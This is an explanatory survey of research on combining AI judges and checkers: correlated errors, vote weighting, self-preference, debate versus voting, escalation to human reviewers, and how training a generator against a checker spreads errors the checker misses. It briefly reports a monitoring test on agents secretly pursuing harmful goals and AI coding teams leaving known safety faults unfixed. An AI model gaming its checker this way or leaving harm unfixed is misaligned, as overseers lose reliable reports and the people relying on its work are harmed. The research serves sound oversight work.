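The panel scored 8 to 22 percentage points below what independent voting would have achieved. It also did no better than its best member. Its 0.2-point lead on MNLI is within the noise, and on SNLI Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat it by 6.5 points.

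Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers barely changed the effective number of votes. Asking the judges to reason in writing before answering raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, the panel had 1.99 effective votes and scored 92.7%, while its best member scored 95.5%.

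Choosing models from different developers helped very little. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.44, as did the two from Meta, while pairs from different developers averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the seven that remained were worth 1.93 votes.

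Some of this shared error may come from the judges interpreting the labels in the same way. Kohli deliberately included equal numbers of items that divided people and items they agreed on, so a judge could be marked wrong for an answer that 40 of the 100 people gave. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, more than half of the errors came from answering "contradiction" too readily. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes, so ambiguity explains only part of the result.

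The figures for people need more caution. Kohli simulated ten people by drawing labels at random from the same pool of 100 that supplied the right answers. A real panel of colleagues with similar training might share more errors than ten strangers do.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on items from the same three datasets. The 32 judges were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes, slightly less than the nine older models. The formula gives an average correlation between 0.43 and 0.49. Most of the developers supplied several of the 32 models, which may account for some of the increase in correlation.

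### Weighting the votes

Giving every judge an equal vote wastes information when some judges are better than others. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 70% of the time, all independently. Their majority is right 86.8% of the time, so the best judge would do better alone. Even with independent errors, an equal vote beats the 90% judge only if the other two are each right more than 75% of the time.

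If the errors are independent and the accuracies are known, the best rule for yes-or-no questions gives a judge with accuracy p a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). The 90% judge gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.85 each, so the two weaker judges can't outvote the stronger one. This rule is no longer the best when errors are correlated, because two judges that make the same mistakes still each get full weight.

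Kohli tried three ways to improve on a simple majority. The first weighted each judge by its accuracy, which requires an answer key. It raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and made no difference elsewhere. The second, the Dawid–Skene method of 1979, needs no answer key because it estimates which labels each judge tends to confuse from how the judges agree and disagree. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about 11% of the gap to independent voting, but lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. The method tends to rate judges that agree with one another as accurate, so a group that shares a mistake can look reliable. The third set the weights using the measured correlations between judges. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

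The accuracy weights had little chance of improving results on MNLI. The judges' accuracies ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%, so the five weakest judges together outweighed the four strongest. Weights this similar can change the result only when labels are tied, which happened on just 11 of 1,000 items. Giving the best judge much more weight might work better, but it would also be closer to using that judge alone.

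Another option is to choose models that miss different items. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and tried replacing one or two of them. On the three inference datasets and a set of online comments, the best replacement raised the panel's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. The replacements ranked between 11th and 32nd on their own, but they helped because the strong models they replaced had largely duplicated one another. However, the researchers chose each winning panel from several thousand candidates and tested it on the same items they had used to choose it, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

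### When the best model beats the vote

Majority voting also scored lower than the best single model on a test of legal knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

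The vote was still much more accurate than a typical model. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, about ten points below the vote. Only four models beat the vote, including Gemini, which scored six points higher.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer almost all of them, but that no vote can extract the right answers. The 98.4% figure is weaker evidence of that knowledge than it looks, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Some of the models' right answers may therefore have been lucky guesses.

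A vote selects one of the models' answers, and so does a router, a program that picks one model for each question. Neither can be right when every model is wrong, so their accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions that at least one model gets right. Chen (2026) studied this limit with 67 models from 21 developers in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*

| Test | Models | Questions | Best single model | At least one model right |
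|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, open-ended maths | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% |

The science test seems to leave the most room for improvement, but it is also the only one of the three on which a model can guess. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions and had the models write their own answers, there were 10 (12.7%) that every model got wrong. With the options, the models had almost never all been wrong on the same question.

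Pairwise correlations between models didn't predict this limit well. On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to them predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of questions, but they did so on 5.2%. That is only 17 questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result does fit the example of the three judges, where the same pairwise overlap allowed very different numbers of joint failures.

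In practice, voting fell far short of the limit. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 of the models and compared each group's vote with the score of its best member. On average, the vote scored 10 points lower on MMLU-Pro and 2 points lower on an easier mixture of tests. Many of these groups resembled the panel with one 90% judge and two 70% judges, in which the weaker members outvote the stronger one. Routers did little better. The best of four captured about 9% of the possible gain on the easier mixture, which could be chance. A router based on GPT-5 mini sent every question to the same model.

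Combining models helped when they were about equally good. Among six models that scored between 74% and 86.5%, the combined answers of three different models scored 2.7 points higher on average than three combined answers from the best one. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. By the formula, three answers from different models were therefore worth 1.6 independent votes, and three from the same model were worth 1.2. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

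### Averaging scores

Averaging judges' scores can reduce bias even if every judge is biased. Suppose an essay deserves 5 out of 10, and three judges with biases of 2, 0 and 1 points give it 7, 5 and 6. Each judge's bias is the sum of a shared part, which is 1 point for all three, and an individual part, which is +1, −1 and 0 respectively. Averaging cancels the individual parts but leaves the shared part, so the average score of 6 is still 1 point too high.

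The average is closer to the truth than the first judge's score but further from it than the second's. If the biases had been +1, −1 and 0, the average would have been exactly right. Adding more judges from the same pool brings the average's error closer to the pool's mean bias, which may be far from zero. If all the models overrate long essays, the average of a hundred of them will consistently overrate long essays too.

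How much a leftover bias matters depends on how people use the scores. A bias that adds a point to every essay doesn't change their ranking, but it can lift a weak essay over a pass mark.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) measured how much bias averaging removes. Ten models rated about 500 sentences from very negative to very positive, and about 500 others for toxicity. Combining each model with three prompts and four rating scales gave 120 judges for each task. The researchers converted all scores to a scale of 1 to 7 and compared them with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people. Some models tended to rate too high and others too low.

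A single judge's scores had an average absolute bias of 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. Averaging three judges based on different models, whose prompts and scales could also differ, reduced this bias by 37.0% and 34.6%. When all three used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were 27.9% and 18.6%. Adding a second judge gave most of the benefit, and judges beyond the third added little.

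If the biases had been independent and centred on zero, averaging three judges would have reduced them by about 42% (1 − 1/√3). The measured reductions were close to that, so most of the bias in these ratings was specific to individual judges. This is compatible with the finding that nine judges were worth two votes, because the two studies measured different things. Bias here means a judge's general leniency or harshness, measured as its average error over some 500 sentences. The typical error on a single sentence was larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. The biases of a lenient judge and a harsh one can cancel out overall even if both rate the same sarcastic remark wrongly.

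Averaging votes can also estimate how people would divide on a question. Li and colleagues compared how their 32 judges split on each item with how 100 people had split. The judges' split estimated the human split about as accurately as the votes of 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. If further judges resembled the first 32, even an unlimited number would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

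### Panels and self-preference

A judge's bias toward its own work is mostly specific to that judge, so averaging scores across a panel should reduce its effect. If one of five judges adds a point to each essay it wrote, the panel's average score for those essays rises by only 0.2 points.

The preference also extends to related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare pairs of answers from all four. They compared the judges on the same answers to rule out differences in answer quality. Every family's answers got more support from its own judge than from the other three, with gaps ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

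In a panel with one judge from each of the four families, that extra support shrinks to a quarter, or between 0.9 and 2.1 points. All four families receive some of it, so the distortion between them is even smaller. A model from a fifth family, with no judge on the panel, would receive none. The choice of judges can therefore affect results. Compared with a balanced panel, other panels changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

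In the same experiment, the judges chose whichever answer came first 78% of the time, and they changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the order was reversed. Adding more judges with this bias wouldn't reduce it. Showing each pair in both orders and combining the verdicts cancels it, though many comparisons then end in a tie.

Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five models reduced self-preference without removing it, and that the reduction came mainly from including accurate judges and less from including models from different families. In their results, GPT-5 scored its own medical answers about 4 points higher than a panel did, which shows how much a single judge can distort a comparison. That panel included another OpenAI model, so it may also have scored GPT-5 slightly too high.

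*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports a much larger reduction. When models chose between résumés written by people and by a language model, GPT-4o's measured bias towards résumés it had written was 82%. Adding two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and taking a majority vote reduced it to 30%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the bias fell from 79% to 23%.

The small models showed little self-preference, but they may still be poor judges of résumés. Random votes would also reduce a panel's self-preference. If one judge always chose its own résumé and two coin tosses decided the other votes, that résumé would win 75% of the time instead of 100%. A panel can become less biased because its members judge better or because they vote at random, and the only way to find out which is to test which résumés are actually stronger.

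### Why an earlier study favoured panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea of replacing one large judge with several small ones. Its panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 cost about an eighth to a seventh as much to run as GPT-4. Each judge decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The table shows how well the verdicts agreed with people's on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

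| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three. It also came closest to the public's ranking of chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. The correlation with that ranking was 0.92 for the panel, 0.88 for its best members and 0.82 for GPT-4.

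The 2024 study's published tables compare its panel with GPT-4 and with each panel member. The panel beat its best member on two of the three question sets and lost to Haiku on HotpotQA. Kohli suggests that these results conflict with the nine-judge study's because the 2024 study compared its panel with the average judge, which a panel beats easily, but that isn't the comparison in the tables.

One reason is that GPT-4, though the most capable model in the study, was a poor judge for this task. Verga and colleagues suspected that it relied on its own knowledge instead of just comparing the two answers. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, so GPT-4's prompt accounted for much of the panel's lead. The three small models were also similar in quality, which is when Chen found that mixing models helps. On SNLI and Colombian law, one model was much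 better than the others, and the vote diluted its answers.

The panel beat its best member by only 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA. A more practical advantage is that users didn't need to know which member was best. Haiku led on two question sets and Command R on the third, and a user who chose Command R for everything would have had the worst judge on HotpotQA. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that rankings varied even more. Across the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, five different models ranked first for sentiment and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first for toxicity in four combinations and ninth in two others.

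The studies in which a single judge beats the panel use the answer key to identify that judge. A user without an answer key can't do this, so the fair comparison for them is between the panel and the model they would have picked. A panel protects them against picking a bad model, such as the one that was right only 57.7% of the time on the Colombian questions.

The 305 marked legal questions were enough to establish that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than each of the other 14 models, but not to rank the next three. A user with that much marked data can compare the leading judge with several panels, including some without the weaker models, and then confirm the choice on examples that weren't used to make it. If no judge clearly leads, a vote among the best few is safer.

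## What to do when checkers disagree

A developer can settle a disagreement between checkers by taking a vote, letting any checker veto the answer, having the checkers discuss it, calling in a stronger checker or asking a person to decide.

To compare these options, take the earlier set of 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and two checkers that each accept 20% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones. Suppose the second checker accepts 60% of the wrong answers that the first accepts, and the two reject right answers independently of each other. Then 24 wrong answers and 648 right ones pass both checkers, while 144 wrong answers and 8 right ones fail both. The checkers disagree about the other 176, of which 32 are wrong and 144 are right.

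About 18% of the disputed answers are wrong, compared with 20% of all answers before any check. One approval and one objection nearly cancel out, so whoever settles the dispute needs new information. The table shows results for several assumed levels of skill at settling disputes.

| How the 176 disputes are settled | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Error left | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
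| Either checker can veto | 24 | 152 | 3.6% | None |
| Discussion, right on half the disputes | 40 | 80 | 5.3% | Several model calls per dispute |
| Stronger checker, right on seven in eight | 28 | 26 | 3.5% | 176 expensive checks |
| Person, right on three in four | 32 | 44 | 4.1% | 176 human reviews |
| Person, always right | 24 | 8 | 2.9% | 176 human reviews |

The veto blocks 32 wrong answers, but also 144 right ones. A discussion that does no better than a coin toss gives the same result as one checker alone. The fallible person lets through more errors than the veto, but keeps 108 of the right answers that the veto blocks.

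In every row, at least 24 wrong answers get through because both checkers accepted them. Even a perfect human reviewer would not catch these, because the reviewer sees only the answers on which the checkers disagree.

A veto works best for a checker that rarely raises false alarms. If the charity's spreadsheet shows that a total is wrong, approval from two language models shouldn't outweigh it. The choice is harder when all the checkers are models. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels of models looked for errors in written reasoning. Counting only the errors that a majority reported gave the fewest false alarms, but it found only 38% to 63% of the errors on four mixed panels, because a majority vote discards any error that only one model notices. On a panel of five frontier models, the majority found 63% of the errors, while counting every error that any model reported found 88%.

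### How discussion turns separate errors into shared ones

Discussion could avoid this loss, because a checker that reads a good objection may recognise an error it had missed. But the checker may also abandon a correct verdict because the others disagree. If two of three independent judges start copying the third, the panel looks more certain but provides only one independent verdict.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured this effect with teams of ten copies of a small model. Each copy answered a question and then revised its answer twice, either after reading the other nine copies' answers and reasoning or after seeing only its own previous answer. On hard science, logic and accounting questions, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen2.5-7B copies agreed with one another after discussion, and the team's vote was right 60.7% of the time. When the copies revised alone,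 81.7% agreed and the vote was right 66.7% of the time. Discussion also used almost three times as many tokens as revising alone.

In a third condition, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems. On hard arithmetic problems, the team of Qwen copies scored 63.2% in this condition and 58.8% after reading each other's work on the actual problem. Some of the unrelated reasoning may have contained useful calculation steps, but this is still a poor result for discussion.

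On the first set of questions, Qwen copies corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers after reading the others' work and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones. The net effect depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If 60 of 100 were right, the copies would gain about eight right answers and lose about eight.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation for such results. In their model, each participant has a score for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. After each round, the participant adds a point for every answer it sees. If the right answer has a score of a out of a total of A, and r of the n answers it sees are right, its new chance of answering correctly is

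(a + r) / (A + n)

Suppose five copies each start with six points for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five answer correctly, and adding one point per answer leaves the chance at 9/15, still 60%. If only one copy answers correctly, the chance falls to 7/15, or 47%, and the wrong answer becomes more likely in the next round. If all five do, it rises to 11/15, or 73%. Groups tend towards agreement, some on the right answer and some on a wrong one, but the average chance of being right doesn't improve. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. Because all five copies see the same answers, their chances also move together, so a later vote has less independent information to combine.

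The participants in this model count answers but don't weigh arguments, so it leaves out the main reason to expect discussion to help. It takes experiments to find out whether real AI models respond more to good arguments than to bad ones.

### Debate compared with a plain vote

Debate between models became popular in 2023, when Yilun Du and colleagues reported that it improved the accuracy of OpenAI's models on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. Several copies of a model answered separately, read one another's answers, revised their own over a few rounds, and then voted. Most later work has also used copies of one model. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 81.5% of the studies it covers did so, 27.8% used different models, and some did both.

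The 2023 comparison was between a debate and a single model's answer. But a debate produces many answers, and voting on many answers improves accuracy even without discussion. To measure the benefit of discussion itself, researchers need to compare a debate with a vote that uses about the same amount of computation.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting on 23 small open models. In the debate, three copies of a model each answered in three rounds, producing nine answers. The vote used nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives the average accuracy.

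| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU, academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer on three of the tasks by 3 to 7 points, much as the 2023 work had found. It did no better than the vote on any of them, and clearly worse on common-sense questions. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because each copy read the others' answers. A vote with the same token budget could have included many more answers, so the comparison gave debate an advantage.

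In discussion, helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones by almost two to one, and nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. But a vote over the same number of answers was at least as accurate. Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that could mislead other researchers. Long debates exceeded the amount of text some models could handle, so those models returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points before they fixed this and by 0.06 points afterwards.

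Choi and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion. Across seven tests, a vote of five Qwen2.5-7B answers averaged 76.9%, and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Qwen's gap comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six tests, the two methods scored about the same. Llama's gap remains when arithmetic is excluded.

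Discussion can do more harm when the models differ in ability. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten groups of three models, drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared the accuracy of each group's vote before and after discussion on three tests, and it fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons. On MMLU, a group with one Llama and two weaker Mistral models dropped from 40.0% to 28.0%. But a group with one of each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4%.

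The result also held for a task closer to checking. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B read search results and decide whether 1,189 events had happened. A vote weighted by the models' stated confidence was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. Discussion lowered accuracy to about 76%, below that of any of the three models alone. Kota attributes this to models switching from correct answers to wrong ones that other models had stated confidently.

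A few studies favour debate. In *MADIAVE* (2025), models inferred unstated features of products, such as the style of a piece of furniture. Two copies of GPT-4o debating for five rounds scored 87.9%, compared with 86.7% for a vote of ten separate answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found a slight average advantage for debate, but only after many wins and losses had cancelled out. Longer discussion doesn't seem to help, since extra rounds before the vote lowered accuracy in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025).

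In another form of debate, models argue opposite sides and a separate judge decides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports mixed results for model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but made no significant difference for three other models. It mostly strengthened the initial beliefs of Claude Sonnet 4 judges. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when those beliefs were accurate and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when they were mistaken. Apart from this study, nearly all the experiments used small or older models, so they are weak evidence about discussion among the strongest current models.

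### The case for diverse groups

The strongest evidence for discussion comes from groups of different models with similar ability. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in a simulated chat room, where they exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. When the models estimated the number of disks in a jar from a photograph, discussion reduced the squared error on a logarithmic scale from 0.195 for the average of their three initial guesses to 0.164 for their agreed estimate. Discussion also improved their ratings of research papers and their forecasts of World Cup results. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion.

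In a test of AI monitoring, the three models rated how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour was. Discussion made their ratings more accurate for 25 records in which the agent was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. Their ratings of 25 harmless records stayed low, which suggests that the models had not simply become more suspicious of everything.

These groups mostly produced numbers and were compared with a simple average of three guesses, which took much less effort than the conversation. A group can improve on an overly moderate average by moving towards the member with the best evidence. A yes-or-no vote leaves less room for that adjustment, which may partly explain why these results differ from those of the debate studies.

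*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues more broadly for diverse groups of AI agents, based on the history of science and mathematical models of research communities. It argues that members with different methods search more widely and keep rival ideas alive longer, and that some can take risks while others stay cautious. For example, most doctors blamed stomach acid for peptic ulcers for decades, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept pursuing the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right.

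The argument is about discovery, where one good idea can make up for many bad ones. Checking resembles discovery while the checkers are looking for possible faults, but not once they must decide which faults are real. The ulcer example also gives a reason to keep checkers apart at first, since early agreement can end the search too soon.

Ferreira and colleagues' results suggest that a mixed group keeps much of its value without any discussion. In 80 groups of three different models, debate scored 88.4% and a vote of nine separate answers from the same models scored 89.4%. Giving copies of one model different personalities lowered accuracy, even when the personalities were nearly identical.

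### Giving someone the authority to act

Finding a fault is of little use if nobody fixes it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) tested teams of AI agents on a task where they could easily find a fault and leave it unfixed. A project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible.

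The researchers compared the share of sepsis cases that each team's program caught with the share that a single agent's program caught. The team's share was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 lower with Opus 4.6. With two less capable models, the gap was 5 points or less.

None of the versions of peer review that were tested reliably closed the gap. Separate reviewers, the other coders or the manager had to approve each piece of work, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

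Naming one coder as safety lead and letting it change any file worked well with three of the five models and unevenly with the other two. The most reliable arrangement, which closed the gap with all five, also included a written safety specification from the manager.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave things for someone else to deal with. Each coder worked on one part, so the whole program often went untested, and agents that did notice harm were less likely to fix it. On average, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team's. That difference shrank to 4 points after a regression controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

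The results were less clear when the teams built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation. A safety lead alone helped inconsistently, and combining one with a written specification worked for four of the five models. The scores also measure how a team balanced two incompatible goals, so they aren't error rates. Still, the sepsis task suggests that when checkers escalate a problem, the recipient needs responsibility for the whole result and the power to change it.

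### Disagreement as a warning sign

Checkers that disagree can at least show which answers need more attention. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, developed a cheap way to measure this in March 2026. A second model reads the generator's answer without writing one of its own, and a program records the probability p that the second model gave to each token. The score, called cross-model perplexity, is

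exp(−average of ln p)

If the second model gives every token a probability of 50%, the score is 2, and if it gives every token 1%, the score is 100. A high score means that the second model gave the answer's tokens low probabilities. For example, if the generator writes that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model that gives 1941 a high probability will give 1942 a low one.

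To test the method, Gorbett and Jana calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. With a useless score, this would happen 50% of the time. On MMLU, the average was 73%, compared with 59% for a score based on the generator's own uncertainty. When the generator is confident in a wrong answer, its uncertainty can't reveal the error, but a second model may be less confident in that answer.

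On MMLU, the second model didn't need to be larger than the first. The best result, 90%, came from using Qwen2.5-7B to check OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another developer. Qwen was 15 percentage points more accurate on the questions, but across all the pairs, the difference in accuracy had almost no relation to how well the method worked.

A stronger second model did help on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. Pairs with a large difference in accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 59% for pairs with a small difference. The second model can detect a wrong fact only if it has learned the right one, and a model of similar ability may lack the same facts. When Qwen checked Mistral 7B, which was almost equally accurate on TriviaQA, the pair scored 42%, worse than chance.

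Having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers takes more computation, but it can work much better. On school maths problems, this method reached 90%, compared with 62% for cross-model perplexity. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct was barely better than chance on MMLU. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the second was never less accurate than the generator, so the figures may not apply to larger models or weaker checkers.

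### Deciding which cases to escalate

An escalation rule uses signals like these to select which answers get a more expensive check. *HCP-MAD* (2026) proposes one that starts with two different models. If they agree, the system accepts their answer. Otherwise they debate, and the system adds more models if the debate stalls. This saves money because most questions never reach the later stages, but if both models make the same error at the start, the system accepts it without further checks.

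In Kota's version with discussion, the three models agreed in the first round on 1,002 of the 1,189 questions, and they were wrong on about 198 of those. A rule that sent only disagreements to people would have given them the other 187 questions and left all of those errors in place.

Kota proposes a stricter rule, which accepts an answer only if the models agree and are all highly confident. Those answers were right 97.9% of the time, but they covered only 47% of the questions (about 559, with about 12 errors). People would have to review the other 630 questions, which contained about 185 of the vote's 197 errors.

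People also have to review some undisputed answers to find errors that every checker accepts with confidence. In the example with two checkers, a reviewer would find one error in every 5.5 disputed answers, but only one in every 28 that both checkers approved. Reviewing all 672 approved answers may cost too much. Reviewing a random sample costs much less, and although it catches few errors, it gives an estimate of how many both checkers miss.

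### People as checkers

These rules assume that people can settle the cases they receive. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person to a more accurate AI tended to make the result worse.

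Recchia and colleagues tested how well non-specialists can check a model's answers. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants estimated the probability that each option was correct, read GPT-4's answer, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

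GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, the participants were right on 74%, or 73% if they also had a list of research questions written by GPT-4. They would have done at least as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer without research.

Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so the research had some value. But many participants treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. A beginner researching a difficult subject for 20 minutes can easily miss the relevant evidence.

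An earlier experiment had seemed more encouraging, because people who talked with a model answered more questions correctly than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that experiment's records for a test of academic knowledge and found that longer conversations went with lower accuracy, and that people who sent the model no messages did best. They suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. If Recchia and colleagues are right, the gain came from combining people's knowledge with the model's, rather than from people getting better at noticing the model's mistakes, and it would disappear once the model could correctly answer every question that the people could.

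These participants were not experts, and specialists might do much better. The results still suggest that people, like model reviewers, should give their own verdict before seeing anyone else's. A reviewer who sees two conflicting verdicts may be less likely to defer than one who sees a single confident answer, but the experiment didn't test this.

Some businesses are now replacing the human check with another AI. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, November 2026) describes a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI. In the survey, 56% had made a major decision based on an AI's output that later proved wrong or misleading, and 35% reported customer complaints as a result. These figures cover AI use in general, so they don't show whether checking one AI with another made such mistakes more or less common.

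A firm can test whether its reviewers, human or AI, add anything by mixing answers it knows to be wrong into their normal work. It can then compare their decisions with the results of accepting every answer from the original model. Recchia and colleagues recommend the same baseline for research on human oversight, because a reviewer who always defers to a good model can score high accuracy without ever catching an error.

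## Training a generator against its checkers

Error rates measured on a generator's answers hold only while the generator stays the same, but developers often use checkers to train the generator. They use reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, with the checker's score as the reward.

This kind of training favours any output that passes the checker, including errors the checker misses. Suppose a developer trains the housing charity's model with the index search as its only checker. The model should stop inventing articles, because the search rejects them. But the search accepts real articles that don't support the claim, and if these are easier to find than supporting ones, the model will cite more of them. If the developer measured a low false acceptance rate (β) before training, when most of the bad citations were inventions, that figure no longer applies.

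### How missed errors spread

In the earlier set of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong, and the checker accepts 40 of those. Suppose 180 of the wrong answers contain visible errors, and the checker accepts one in nine of these. The other 20 contain hidden errors, and it accepts them all. It also accepts nine in ten right answers. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

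| Rounds of training | Answers that are wrong | β | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 56% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 91% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 100% | 90.7% |
| 20 | 17.1% | 100% | 91.7% |
| 30 | 37.1% | 100% | 93.7% |

Training greatly reduces errors at first, because the visible ones almost disappear. Hidden errors then replace right answers, because the checker rejects a tenth of right answers but no hidden errors. After 30 rounds, the generator is wrong nearly twice as often as before training. If the checker had never rejected a right answer, hidden errors would have levelled off at 2.4%.

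The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that figure would see steady progress. Real training is less regular, and developers usually limit how far a model can move from its starting point. They can also stop early, here after two rounds, but they would need a different checker to know when to stop.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the general rule behind such examples. It has the same form as an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection:

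change in the average level of a trait = covariance of ω and s

Here ω is the factor by which training changes an output's probability, and s measures how much of the trait the output has. For hidden errors, s is 1 if an answer contains one and 0 otherwise. In the first round, ω for answers with hidden errors is 1/0.76, or about 1.32, so the covariance is 0.02 × 1.32 − 0.02, and their share rises from 2% to 2.6%. A trait can spread without being part of the reward, as long as it already occurs in some answers and is more common in those that score well.

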